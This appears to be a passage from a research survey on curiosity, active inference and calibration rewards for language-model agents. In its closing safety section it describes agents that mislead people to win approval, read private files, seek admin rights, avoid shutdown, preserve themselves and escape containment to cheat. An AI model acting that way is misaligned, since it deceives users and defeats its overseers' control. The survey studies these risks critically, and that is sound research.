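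The diversity figure is a best case, and diverse states are not necessarily useful, as the results in Craftax show. For example, a terminal full of random characters would also count as diverse. A win over GPT-5.6 Sol does not isolate the effect of exploration either, because a model trained specifically on terminals has an advantage over a general-purpose one. Isolating the effect would require training two copies of the same starting model, one on the explorer's data and the other on an equal amount of data from ordinary use, like the comparison Güzel and colleagues made. The result also covers only one stage of training, so it does not show whether exploration could replace pretraining.

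### Agents that ignore what they find

Collecting the right experience helps only if the model uses it. In PROWL, training updates the world model on the recordings whether or not the explorer identified anything useful in them. An agent working on a task usually has fixed weights, so it has to identify a useful discovery to benefit from it.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting complete solutions where agents would come across them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, they put a file named "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, they added a command whose documentation said it returned the complete solution. The table gives the range of results for the three language models they tested.

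| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b encountered the AppWorld documentation in 97.5% of runs but used the command in 0.5%. Its success rate rose by 11.4 points on Terminal-Bench, but only 2.6 on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-Bench.

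The researchers had another language model classify the reasoning of agents that saw a solution and did not use it, to check whether they were being honest or suspected a trap. It found no case in which an agent avoided the solution out of suspicion, and in most cases the agents never mentioned the solution in their reasoning. The agents used the solution much more often when the researchers put it in the prompt.

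With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b used 46% of the planted answers it discovered on Terminal-Bench, up from 18%. Removing a specialised file-editing tool roughly doubled their use on SWE-Bench but lowered the success rate. Telling agents to explore first raised scores by 2.6 points on average even on the original benchmarks, which suggests that exploring is useful when nobody has planted an answer.

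Training on a narrow set of tasks had the opposite effect. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned one model on AppWorld tasks and another on more varied terminal tasks, then tested both on AppWorld. The AppWorld-trained model solved more tasks on a single attempt, 44.2% against 34.5%, but used the planted solution less often, in 3.7% of runs against 6.3%. Given ten attempts, it also solved slightly fewer tasks, 65.8% against 69.0%. The researchers suspect that expert demonstrations teach an agent to look for what it expects, because the environment rarely contradicts the plan in those demonstrations. They tried three kinds of fine-tuning to correct this, including one that removed files partway through a task and later restored them, but none increased agents' use of the planted solutions.

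All three were forms of imitation. *Self-Generated World Knowledge* describes a reward that addresses the problem more directly. An agent explores an unfamiliar website before it receives a task and writes down what it has learned. During training, its reward is how much those notes raise its success rate. If the rate rises from 40% to 55%, the reward is 0.15, and if the agent ignores the notes, the reward is zero. After training, the agent explores new sites without any reward.

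The method improved the performance of Qwen3-30B and Seed-OSS-36B by 20% on WebVoyager and WebWalker, two tests of web navigation. The agent learned its curiosity-like exploration from success on tasks, so people still had to provide tasks and a way to check them. With the generated notes, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also outperformed Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. Gemini had no notes, so this comparison mainly shows how much it helps to look around a site before using it.

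## What each objective does to a model's calibration

To decide whether to explore, ask a question or act at once, an agent needs a reasonably accurate estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Active inference and curiosity both depend on such estimates. Rewarding certainty changes them directly, because a model can get more reward just by becoming more confident.

### How researchers measure calibration

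A language model's confidence can be measured as the probability it gives to its answer, a number it writes after the answer, or the share of its repeated attempts that give the same answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on 50 questions and gets 40 right, then reports 60% on another 50 and gets 30 right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05.

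A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. If the same model reported 70% on all 100 questions, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't show which answers to check. AUROC measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.62 for the model's original confidence reports and would be 0.5 if the model always reported 70%. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, report that methods with good overall calibration are often poor at separating right from wrong answers to the same question.

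General overconfidence is the easier fault to repair. Developers can divide a model's scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested the small model Qwen3-1.7B on 600 multiple-choice questions. Its average confidence was 96%, but it got 57% right. A temperature of about 10.5 cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.391 to 0.074. Adjusting the temperature cannot in general repair a model that is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

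Proper scoring rules penalize both faults. For a reported confidence q, the log loss is −ln q if the answer is right and −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. The Brier score is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The table shows the average scores for an answer that is right 60% of the time. It also shows a certainty reward, which is the negative entropy of the reported probabilities.

| Reported confidence | Average log loss (lower is better) | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Certainty reward (higher is better) |
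|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.250 | −0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.240 | −0.673 |
| 0.80 | 0.778 | 0.280 | −0.500 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.392 | −0.056 |

Both scoring rules are best at 0.60. Reporting 0.99 instead adds a KL divergence of 1.175 nats to the average log loss.

The certainty reward is highest when the model reports 0.99, and would be higher still at 1. It is also a log loss with its sign reversed, but it averages over the model's own probabilities instead of actual outcomes. For a report of 0.99, the average loss is 0.056 under the model's own probabilities and 1.848 under actual outcomes.

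### Free energy and beliefs that are too narrow

Next-token loss is a log loss, so pretraining favours true probabilities for tokens. Adding hidden variables and minimising variational free energy should also give a model an explicit belief about those variables, with its own uncertainty. But the free energy equals the log loss only if that belief matches the exact posterior, and large models have to use a simpler approximation.

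A common simplification treats hidden variables as independent. Suppose two quantities each have a standard deviation of 1 under the exact posterior, with a correlation of −0.9 because the data determine their sum more precisely than either quantity alone. The independent bell curves that minimise free energy each have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.81), or 0.44. The agent's 95% interval for either quantity then contains the true value only 61% of the time.

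The narrowness comes from the direction of the KL divergence in the formula. KL(q ‖ posterior) is large if the belief q gives substantial probability to values that have almost none under the posterior, but much smaller if q leaves out values that are plausible under the posterior. If the posterior has two separate peaks, a single bell curve will often fit one and miss the other. The approximation can also distort the generative model, since training may produce a model whose posterior is easy to approximate instead of one that predicts better.

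Even an exact posterior is wrong if the generative model is wrong. In the earlier example, seeing wet grass once raised the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.659. Suppose five people report the same patch of wet grass, and the agent models their reports as independent evidence. The agent then gives rain a probability of 0.999, although the reports together justify only 0.659. This belief is the exact posterior under the agent's model, so changing it cannot lower the agent's free energy. Surprise would be 0.892 instead of 1.730 under a model in which the reports are copies of one observation, so the agent could find the mistake by comparing models, but only if it considers the better one.

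Representing a model's beliefs explicitly lets people see how uncertain it is, but doesn't make it well calibrated. For example, Prakki's prompt-choosing agent was overconfident even though anyone could read its beliefs.

Apparently no one has built an active inference system the size of a large language model, so there is no calibration test at that scale. Designs that attach active inference to a frozen language model do not provide one either. For example, the accuracy of PUMA, the automated counsellor, does not show whether clients were at a given stage 80% of the time when PUMA gave that stage a probability of 80%.

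### What certainty rewards do to confidence

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), which introduced Intuitor, argues that rewarding self-certainty leads a model to practise its reasoning until it finds the result more convincing. The table above shows the risk that the model will find its answers more convincing without getting more of them right.

Training on one's own answers does not have to cause this. If a model draws samples y exactly from its own distribution p and trains to make them more likely, the average gradient is

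E[∇ ln p(y)] = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always sum to one. Some samples become more likely and others less so, with no overall drift. A certainty reward breaks this balance by giving more weight to the samples the model already favours.

Ordinary training choices can also harm calibration. Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds without any certainty reward. Accuracy barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but the final model was overconfident by 4.9 percentage points, even though they had calibrated the starting model. In the 20% of answers the model was most confident about, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

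Most of the drift came from training on each answer twice, and the rest came from a sampling rule that discarded unlikely tokens. In a single run without either, the entropy of the model's answers stayed at about 0.29 nats. The researchers could also correct most of the overconfidence afterwards without new labels, by choosing a temperature that restored the average entropy of the calibrated starting model. Calibrating that starting model still requires labelled answers.

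Certainty rewards raise confidence much further. In the programming experiments by Jin and colleagues, the entropy of responses fell from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21 with these rewards, but only to 0.92 with rewards from test cases. After 105 steps, training on self-certainty had raised the certainty of both correct and incorrect programs, so the two groups overlapped more. The model trained with test cases separated them better on all four measures of certainty. This is direct evidence that training on self-certainty makes a model's certainty worse at distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones, though it does not give a calibration error.

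Majority voting has a similar effect on confidence measured by agreement among a model's attempts. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked individual problems during training and found that the model lost the ability to solve far more problems than it learned to solve. Once the model's attempts agree on a wrong answer, there is no disagreement to show that the answer needs checking.

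*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on the other side. Its method generates ten answers to each question and ranks them by the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens in the final answer. It then trains a reward model on these rankings and uses the reward model's scores to train the language model.

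| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.161 | 0.051 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6% | 88.1% | 0.122 | 0.125 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% | 61.1% | 0.251 | 0.196 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.7% | 58.6% | 0.429 | 0.419 |

Gemma's large improvement on ARC Easy is less surprising because most of its original calibration error came from underconfidence, the one fault that a certainty reward should fix. Gemma was right 97% of the time, so overconfidence could add at most 0.03 to its original ECE of 0.161, and underconfidence must have added at least 0.13. Phi-2's ECE fell by less than its accuracy rose, so the extra right answers could explain the whole change if the model was overconfident to begin with.

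The method is also probably safer than Intuitor because the starting model ranks the answers once, with its weights frozen. The language model therefore cannot raise its reward later just by inflating its own probabilities.

*Less Data Approximates More* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines the certainty reward with a few verified solutions. The method measures whether a model's confidence in its final answer builds up over the steps of its reasoning. If it does, the certainty reward gets more weight. If not, the model learns mainly from the verified solution. With few verified solutions available, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 54.1% on three cybersecurity tests and MMLU, compared with 49.4% for Intuitor and 39.8% before training. Human reviewers found that poorly supported reasoning tended to score low on this measure, but a high score did not guarantee sound reasoning.

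### Uncertainty that more data can remove

Curiosity requires more than calibration. Zhang, Cui and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. A 50% forecast may be perfectly calibrated both for a fair coin and for a fact the forecaster could look up, but only the fact is worth exploring.

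Comparing several models' predictions can separate noise from uncertainty that more data would reduce, which a single probability cannot do. If two models both give a coin a 0.5 chance of heads, their predictions match, so the uncertainty is treated as noise. If one gives 0.1 and the other 0.9, their average is still 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each model's own entropy is only 0.325 nats, and the remaining 0.368 comes from their disagreement, which observing the coin should reduce. Plan2Explore's reward is also based on disagreement between models.

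Ensembles take a lot of compute at the scale of language models. Five copies of the largest K2-Horizon model would have almost 1.9 trillion parameters, and training them independently would mean pretraining five times. Starting every copy from one pretrained model would avoid most of that compute, but the copies would share any errors from pretraining and could agree on them.

The disagreement bonus in CDE uses a version that needs less compute, with several output heads on one critic. The heads add little to the critic's size, but Yang and colleagues note that the critic is usually about as large as the language model. GRPO avoids this overhead because it has no critic. Dai and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off at around four heads, and took this as a sign that a few heads capture most of the epistemic uncertainty. It could also mean that heads built on the same network cannot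 differ much in their estimates.

Curiosity can also harm calibration when it determines which results a model trains on, rather than only which situations are visited. Suppose a door sticks one time in ten. An explorer may try the door far more often than people do, and a world model trained on all the results will still learn a probability of 10%. But if the system replays the surprising recordings, those of the door sticking, nine times as often as the others, the model will learn 50%. PROWL's buffer favours recordings with large errors, so it could cause this problem in a world with more randomness than Minecraft.

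### Verifiable rewards and the curiosity bonus

Verifiable rewards check answers against the truth, but they also push a model towards certainty. Suppose that for questions of a certain kind, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right otherwise. A model that gives A with probability 0.60 earns an average reward of 0.52, and one that gives A with probability 0.99 earns 0.598. Always giving A earns the most, 0.60. If people treat the model's probability of giving an answer as its confidence in that answer, the model is overconfident.

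Reinforcement Pre-Training has the same weakness, because it rewards exact matches with the next token. RLP's reward uses the log probability of the actual token, so it keeps the incentive to report true probabilities.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured how GRPO training affected the calibration of Qwen3-8B. During training, the model's average confidence on the 2024 AIME rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Whether its calibration got worse depends on the measure. Across five mathematics tests, the ECE of its stated confidence improved from 0.435 to 0.372 because its accuracy rose by 11 points, but its AUROC worsened from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance.

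Dai and colleagues observed this loss of discrimination during training and called it calibration collapse. Early in GRPO training, their 4-billion-parameter model gave correct answers higher probability than wrong ones. The gap shrank and eventually disappeared, so the model was equally confident whether or not it was right. With the perplexity bonus, the gap lasted throughout training.

They also proved that the bonus has the right tendency, since it weighs most heavily against confident mistakes. An ordinary entropy bonus is less selective, because the entropy at each step is the same whichever token the model chooses.

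This corrects only part of the problem. The evidence is a difference in average perplexity for one model, which shows that the model's confidence still carried information but not that it matched accuracy. The correction also depends on both the answer key and the bonus. Some of the benefit may come from keeping the model's output varied. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that GRPO raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses, and that a plain entropy bonus reduced the resulting overconfidence.

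### Putting a scoring rule in the reward

A more direct remedy is to reward accurate confidence. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an early version by Stangel and colleagues that treats confidence as a bet, so a model gains most when it is confident and right and loses most when it is confident and wrong. But if calibration is the only goal, a model can score very well by giving answers it knows are wrong and reporting zero confidence in them.

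Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding the Brier score to the usual reward for correctness. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence that the model writes after its answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to report is p, and the average reward is then p². This rises with p, so the model also has a reason to choose the answer most likely to be right.

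Log loss does not work here, even though it is a proper scoring rule. The table compares average rewards when the model reports its true probability.

| Probability that the answer is right | Correctness with Brier score | Correctness with log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.311 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.073 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.575 |

With log loss, a deliberately wrong answer scores better than an honest attempt that has a 60% chance of success. Giving more weight to correctness lowers the chance of success below which this happens, but never removes the problem, because log loss has no upper limit.

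Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence to answer. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other tests | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
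| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other tests, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.21, which is better than with correctness-only training but still large. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

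The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty that RLCR models produce before stating their confidence. Without that analysis, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model to write such an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A model trained with a scoring rule can still become poorly calibrated, depending on the training algorithm. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained a tiny model to predict chance events and found that GRPO pushed its forecasts to the highest or lowest available value, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.24. With PPO, or with GRPO without division by the standard deviation of rewards, the ECE stayed below 0.01.

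For example, suppose an event has a 60% chance, and the Brier score is used to grade a group of two forecasts, 0.60 and 0.99. The forecast of 0.99 scores slightly better if the event happens and much worse if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in size, so in both cases the better forecast gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1. The forecast of 0.99 then has the higher average advantage, because it scores better 60% of the time.

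Work in 2026 has tested whether improving calibration necessarily reduces accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues argue that the two goals conflict in an overconfident model because making right answers more probable also tends to raise confidence, which the calibration term is meant to lower. Their method, DCPO, therefore trains the answer tokens only on correctness and the tokens that state the confidence only on calibration. The table gives results for stated confidence on the 2024 AIME.

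| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 0.534 | 0.674 |
| GRPO | 40.0% | 0.515 | 0.556 |
| RLCR | 32.8% | 0.224 | 0.823 |
| DCPO | 41.6% | 0.188 | 0.914 |

RLCR's 7-point loss here amounts to about two of the 30 problems. Across all five mathematics tests, it scored 56.5%, compared with 57.4% for GRPO when both models had to state their confidence, so the usual loss is smaller than this table suggests. DCPO averaged 60.8%, with an ECE of 0.128 compared with RLCR's 0.139.

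DCPO's confidence reward has a theoretical flaw. It is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, and absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, reporting 0.60 gives an average absolute error of 0.48, while an overconfident report of 0.99 gives only 0.40. DCPO reduces the problem by using a target that mixes each answer's result with the success rate of its group of attempts. With equal weights and five of eight attempts right, the target is 0.81 for a right answer and 0.31 for a wrong one. A model that could not tell its right attempts from its wrong ones would still do best by reporting 0.81, well above its true rate of 0.625. The good results suggest that Qwen3-8B could partly tell them apart.

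The gains in discrimination may also depend on how training begins. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared RLCR, DCPO and a third method, CoCA, on 16 tests. Without supervised fine-tuning on confidence beforehand, all three methods improved ECE and the Brier score during training but worsened AUROC. The models wrote only a few different confidence values for each question, so reinforcement learning had few to choose between. Adding the fine-tuning step first doubled the number of values they tried and improved all three measures without reducing accuracy.

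## What a system trained on these objectives would seek, and the safety arguments

A well-calibrated model can still do harm, because calibration concerns the accuracy of its beliefs and not what it does with them. Supporters of active inference argue that it also makes an agent's aims safer, mainly because the agent keeps its preferences separate from its beliefs, so people can read them. Critics argue that an agent that acts to reduce error, gain information or keep its options open has a reason to control its surroundings. Most of this debate is theoretical, because agents trained on these objectives act mainly in games and simulations.

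### Preferences that people can read

*Active Inference* (2026) gives a general argument that active inference agents are transparent. Such an agent always chooses actions by the same rule, so unexpected behaviour must come from its beliefs, its preferences or the assumptions in its model, all of which people can in principle inspect.

An agent's preferences are easiest to read in small tables. In another paper, *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen concedes that in complex environments a table of preferences is no easier to read than a neural network's weights, and therefore proposes writing the agent's beliefs and preferences in ordinary language. A language model interprets the sentences and ranks plans by expected free energy, G. It assesses G twice, first by information and fit with the preferences, then by risk and ambiguity, and keeps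 reasoning until the two assessments agree.

However, a written preference affects behaviour only through the language model that interprets it, and earlier training has shaped that model. Suppose the preferences include "do not delete files the user needs", but developers rewarded the model during training for finishing tasks quickly. The model may then underestimate the chance that the user needs a file, so that deleting it gets the best score. The preference remains readable but no longer governs what the agent does. Comparing the two rankings may not reveal the mistake, because the same model produces both.

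Wen raises a similar objection to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. He argues that a model could learn to write safe-sounding responses that do not match its behaviour. He also acknowledges that natural language may not make his own design transparent.

Even a preference that works as intended may not lead an agent to consult people. The laboratory assistant in Wen's example corrects the acidity on its own because that plan scores better than asking someone. A designer who wants it to ask first has to add a preference for asking that is strong enough to change the ranking.

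Wen's second safety claim is that agents would limit their use of resources. In his example, an agent sets aside a puzzle after spending 15 minutes and a million tokens on it. But he expects agents to learn such limits under evolutionary pressure, and the standard formula for G has no term for computation or energy. A developer could impose a token limit on an agent with any objective, but that would not rule out harmful plans that are short.

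The third claim concerns modular agents, where higher-level agents pass preferences down to lower ones, with human values at the top. An error can spread upwards only if a higher-level agent approves it. Several agents can also check an important decision. If three checkers each miss a dangerous plan 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. If they run on the same language model and make the same errors, all three still miss it 10% of the time. The design also lets a high-level agent create new agents with different preferences when progress stalls, although Wen suggests putting fixed safety constraints in their prompts.

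Wen proposed testing the design on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The tests would measure whether agents accept correction during a task, keep to their original constraints and produce human-like reasoning. He described the work as conceptual, and no results from these tests appear to have been published. Success on ARC would be limited evidence of safety, because an agent solving grid puzzles has little to gain from ignoring its constraints.

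Wen predicts that his agents would gather resources and try to preserve themselves, because both help to minimise free energy. He recommends watching for survival strategies among agents that the system is about to replace. Because he expects these tendencies, his safety case depends on people noticing them in the written record.

### Incentives to control and to gather information

An agent can lower its prediction error by learning about the world or by making the world more predictable. Suppose half of a café's customers prefer tea and half prefer coffee. If an ordering assistant makes no recommendation, the customers order what they prefer. If it recommends tea, all the tea drinkers and 90% of the coffee drinkers order tea.

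| Assistant's action | Average prediction error for the order | Information gained about the customer's taste |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Recommend tea | 0.199 | 0.036 |

An assistant that minimises prediction error recommends tea, and most coffee drinkers end up with the wrong drink. An assistant that minimises expected free energy (G) and prefers the two orders equally makes no recommendation, because it learns more when people choose without one. So only some of these objectives give a system an incentive to make people predictable.

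Kulveit and colleagues predict that language models would start to change the world to fit their predictions, which depends on the same incentive. Next-token training does not create that incentive, but rewarding a whole sequence of actions for low prediction error would. The researchers also expect models that observe the results of their actions to become more aware of themselves. They compare this to a person watching dozens of security-camera feeds, who could find themselves on the screens by waving a hand.

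An agent might also tamper with its own observations. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) discusses Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter what it observes. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent rewarded for correct predictions would use the box, as would an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, but that a knowledge-seeking agent would not use it consistently. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

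*AIXIjs* (2017) describes knowledge-seeking agents, whose only goal is to gain information. Their appeal is that nobody has to design a reward. Once someone has chosen a prior and a class of models, the amount of knowledge gained is an objective quantity. But that quantity doesn't depend on whether anyone agreed to share the information.

Suppose a counselling assistant considers eight explanations for a client's problem equally likely. It can gain at most 0.693 nats of information from the answer to a yes-or-no question, while reading the client's private messages might identify the correct explanation and gain it 2.079 nats. PUMA, the automated counsellor that Luo and colleagues built, can only choose what to say. A similar assistant with access to the client's files would have a reason to read them, unless its preferences or a penalty for intrusion outweighed the value of the information.

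Hibbard (2014) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that agents will seek information even when others consider it secret, because better information helps them achieve almost any goal. A curiosity reward strengthens this incentive by also giving the agent a reason to seek information that its task does not require.

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions affect what happens next, so by definition it rewards influence. An assistant with four commands, each with a different result, has an empowerment of 1.386 nats. This rises to 2.773 nats if administrator rights give it 16 such commands, and falls to zero if someone switches it off. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to acquire those rights and avoid being switched off, whatever its task.

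Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that power-seeking can arise even when power brings no immediate reward. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, and Self-AIXI, a version that learns by predicting its own actions. As Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches the optimal policy, a lower bound on its empowerment (how much its actions can affect its future) rises. But this only brings the bound closer to the empowerment the agent already has. The bound can be exact whether empowerment is low or high, so the result does not show that the agent would move to situations where it has more. The paper reports no experiments.

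Hibbard gives an example from an Othello program he wrote in 1980, which learned how much weight to give different features of a position. The program improved greatly when he added a feature for the number of moves it had minus the number its opponent had. Nobody in his university department could then beat it, and it often left people with only one or two legal moves. Restricting an opponent is good play in Othello, and the feature gained weight because it helped the program win. The example shows that limiting other people's choices can be useful to an agent, but it doesn't show that agents seek power for its own sake.

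None of these intrinsic objectives specifies what people want. Suppose two experiments would give a laboratory agent the same amount of information, but one would use up the only sample of a patient's tumour. An agent that values only information would be indifferent between them. Researchers have observed a milder form of this problem in games, where an agent could earn a novelty reward for losing a life.

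The failures researchers have observed in curious agents mostly involve wasted effort, such as watching a noisy television or jerking a camera around. They do not show agents trying to take control from people, but these agents had almost no means of doing so.

### Limiting preferences and confining exploration

One reply is that an active inference agent can have limited ambitions, because its preferences may be met when an observation occurs only some of the time, whereas a reward can keep rising. Suppose an agent prefers a gauge to read "full" with probability 0.9. If the reading reveals the hidden state exactly, expected free energy (G), which the agent minimizes, is 0 when it expects "full" 90% of the time and 0.071 when it expects it 99% of the time, so it has no reason to tighten its control. But if the remaining variation is noise that teaches it nothing, G is 0.325 at 90% and 0.127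 at 99%, so the agent tries to increase its control even though its preference is the same.

Designers could also include human approval among the preferred observations. Suppose they give approval a probability of 0.99 and objection 0.01, and that an honest explanation of a plan wins approval 70% of the time and a misleading one 95%. Preference fit is then −1.389 for the honest explanation and −0.240 for the misleading one. The person's response to the honest explanation can provide at most 0.611 nats of information, which is less than the gap of 1.149, so the agent misleads. Hibbard gives a more extreme case, in which an agent drugs people to get their approval.

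It would be better for the system to prefer that people truly consent, and to treat what they say as evidence of consent. But consent would then be a hidden state, and people may not be able to find its representation in a large neural network.

Confining curiosity to a simulator is more practical. PROWL's explorer, for example, could do no damage outside Minecraft. Developers can also deploy only the model that learned from the exploration. If they deploy the explorer, its habits may carry over, as another curious agent's did between levels of Super Mario Bros.

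The simulator also has to contain the agent. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. These incidents show that containment can fail, though they are not evidence that curiosity makes agents escape.

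### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that makes predictions without preferring any outcome. This "Scientist AI" would have a world model that generates causal theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. Like active inference, it relies on Bayesian beliefs with explicit uncertainty, but it has no preference distribution and does not choose actions to reach preferred observations.

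Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier trained on log loss does not meet this definition, but a classifier that gives one class twice as much weight does. An active inference agent meets it whenever its preferences are unequal.

The design also keeps the system from imitating the goals of the people who wrote its training text. If an advertisement says a medicine is safe, the system treats as fact only that the advertisement makes this claim. It separately estimates whether the medicine is safe, and considers other explanations for the claim, such as the seller's wish to make money.

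Bengio and colleagues accept that a predictor rewarded for long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. They would therefore train it on a fixed dataset, with an objective that does not depend on what happens after it answers. It would also keep no memory between questions.

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If depositors read that a bank run is likely, they may start one, while a reassuring forecast may prevent it, so either forecast could prove accurate. One remedy is to ask how likely the outcome would be if nobody saw the forecast. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead has a separate program choose among such self-consistent forecasts by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted risk of harm.

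Information gain still has a use in this design. The system would suggest experiments that should reduce its uncertainty about competing theories, and people would run or simulate them. Bengio and colleagues recognise that the system might still try to tamper with the source of the information. They propose excluding such tampering from the experiments it can consider and using a guardrail to block dangerous suggestions.

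The 2026 paper turns this into a formal safety case. Its main requirement is that neither training nor developers' choice between saved versions ever favours a predictor because of the effects of its answers. Developers may add later events to the dataset for a new training run. A predictor's answers can therefore influence its successor's data, as in the loop Kulveit and colleagues describe, but training does not reward that influence.

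The paper's main theorem is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share, before training, of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The result depends on whether both quantities are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

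They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, and a real network's errors are unlikely to be independent. A single false belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, could cause most of the 10,000 errors. The safety case therefore depends heavily on how rare errors with a common cause are among otherwise accurate predictors.

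The researchers propose searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. They have not specified a complete algorithm for separating claims from facts in the training data. The safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on the predictor.

Scientist AI is still under development at LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero is building it on the principle that understanding can be separated from preferences about how the world unfolds. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, still described the system as being built.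 LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organisation is also researching extensions that act as agents, which would need their own safety case.
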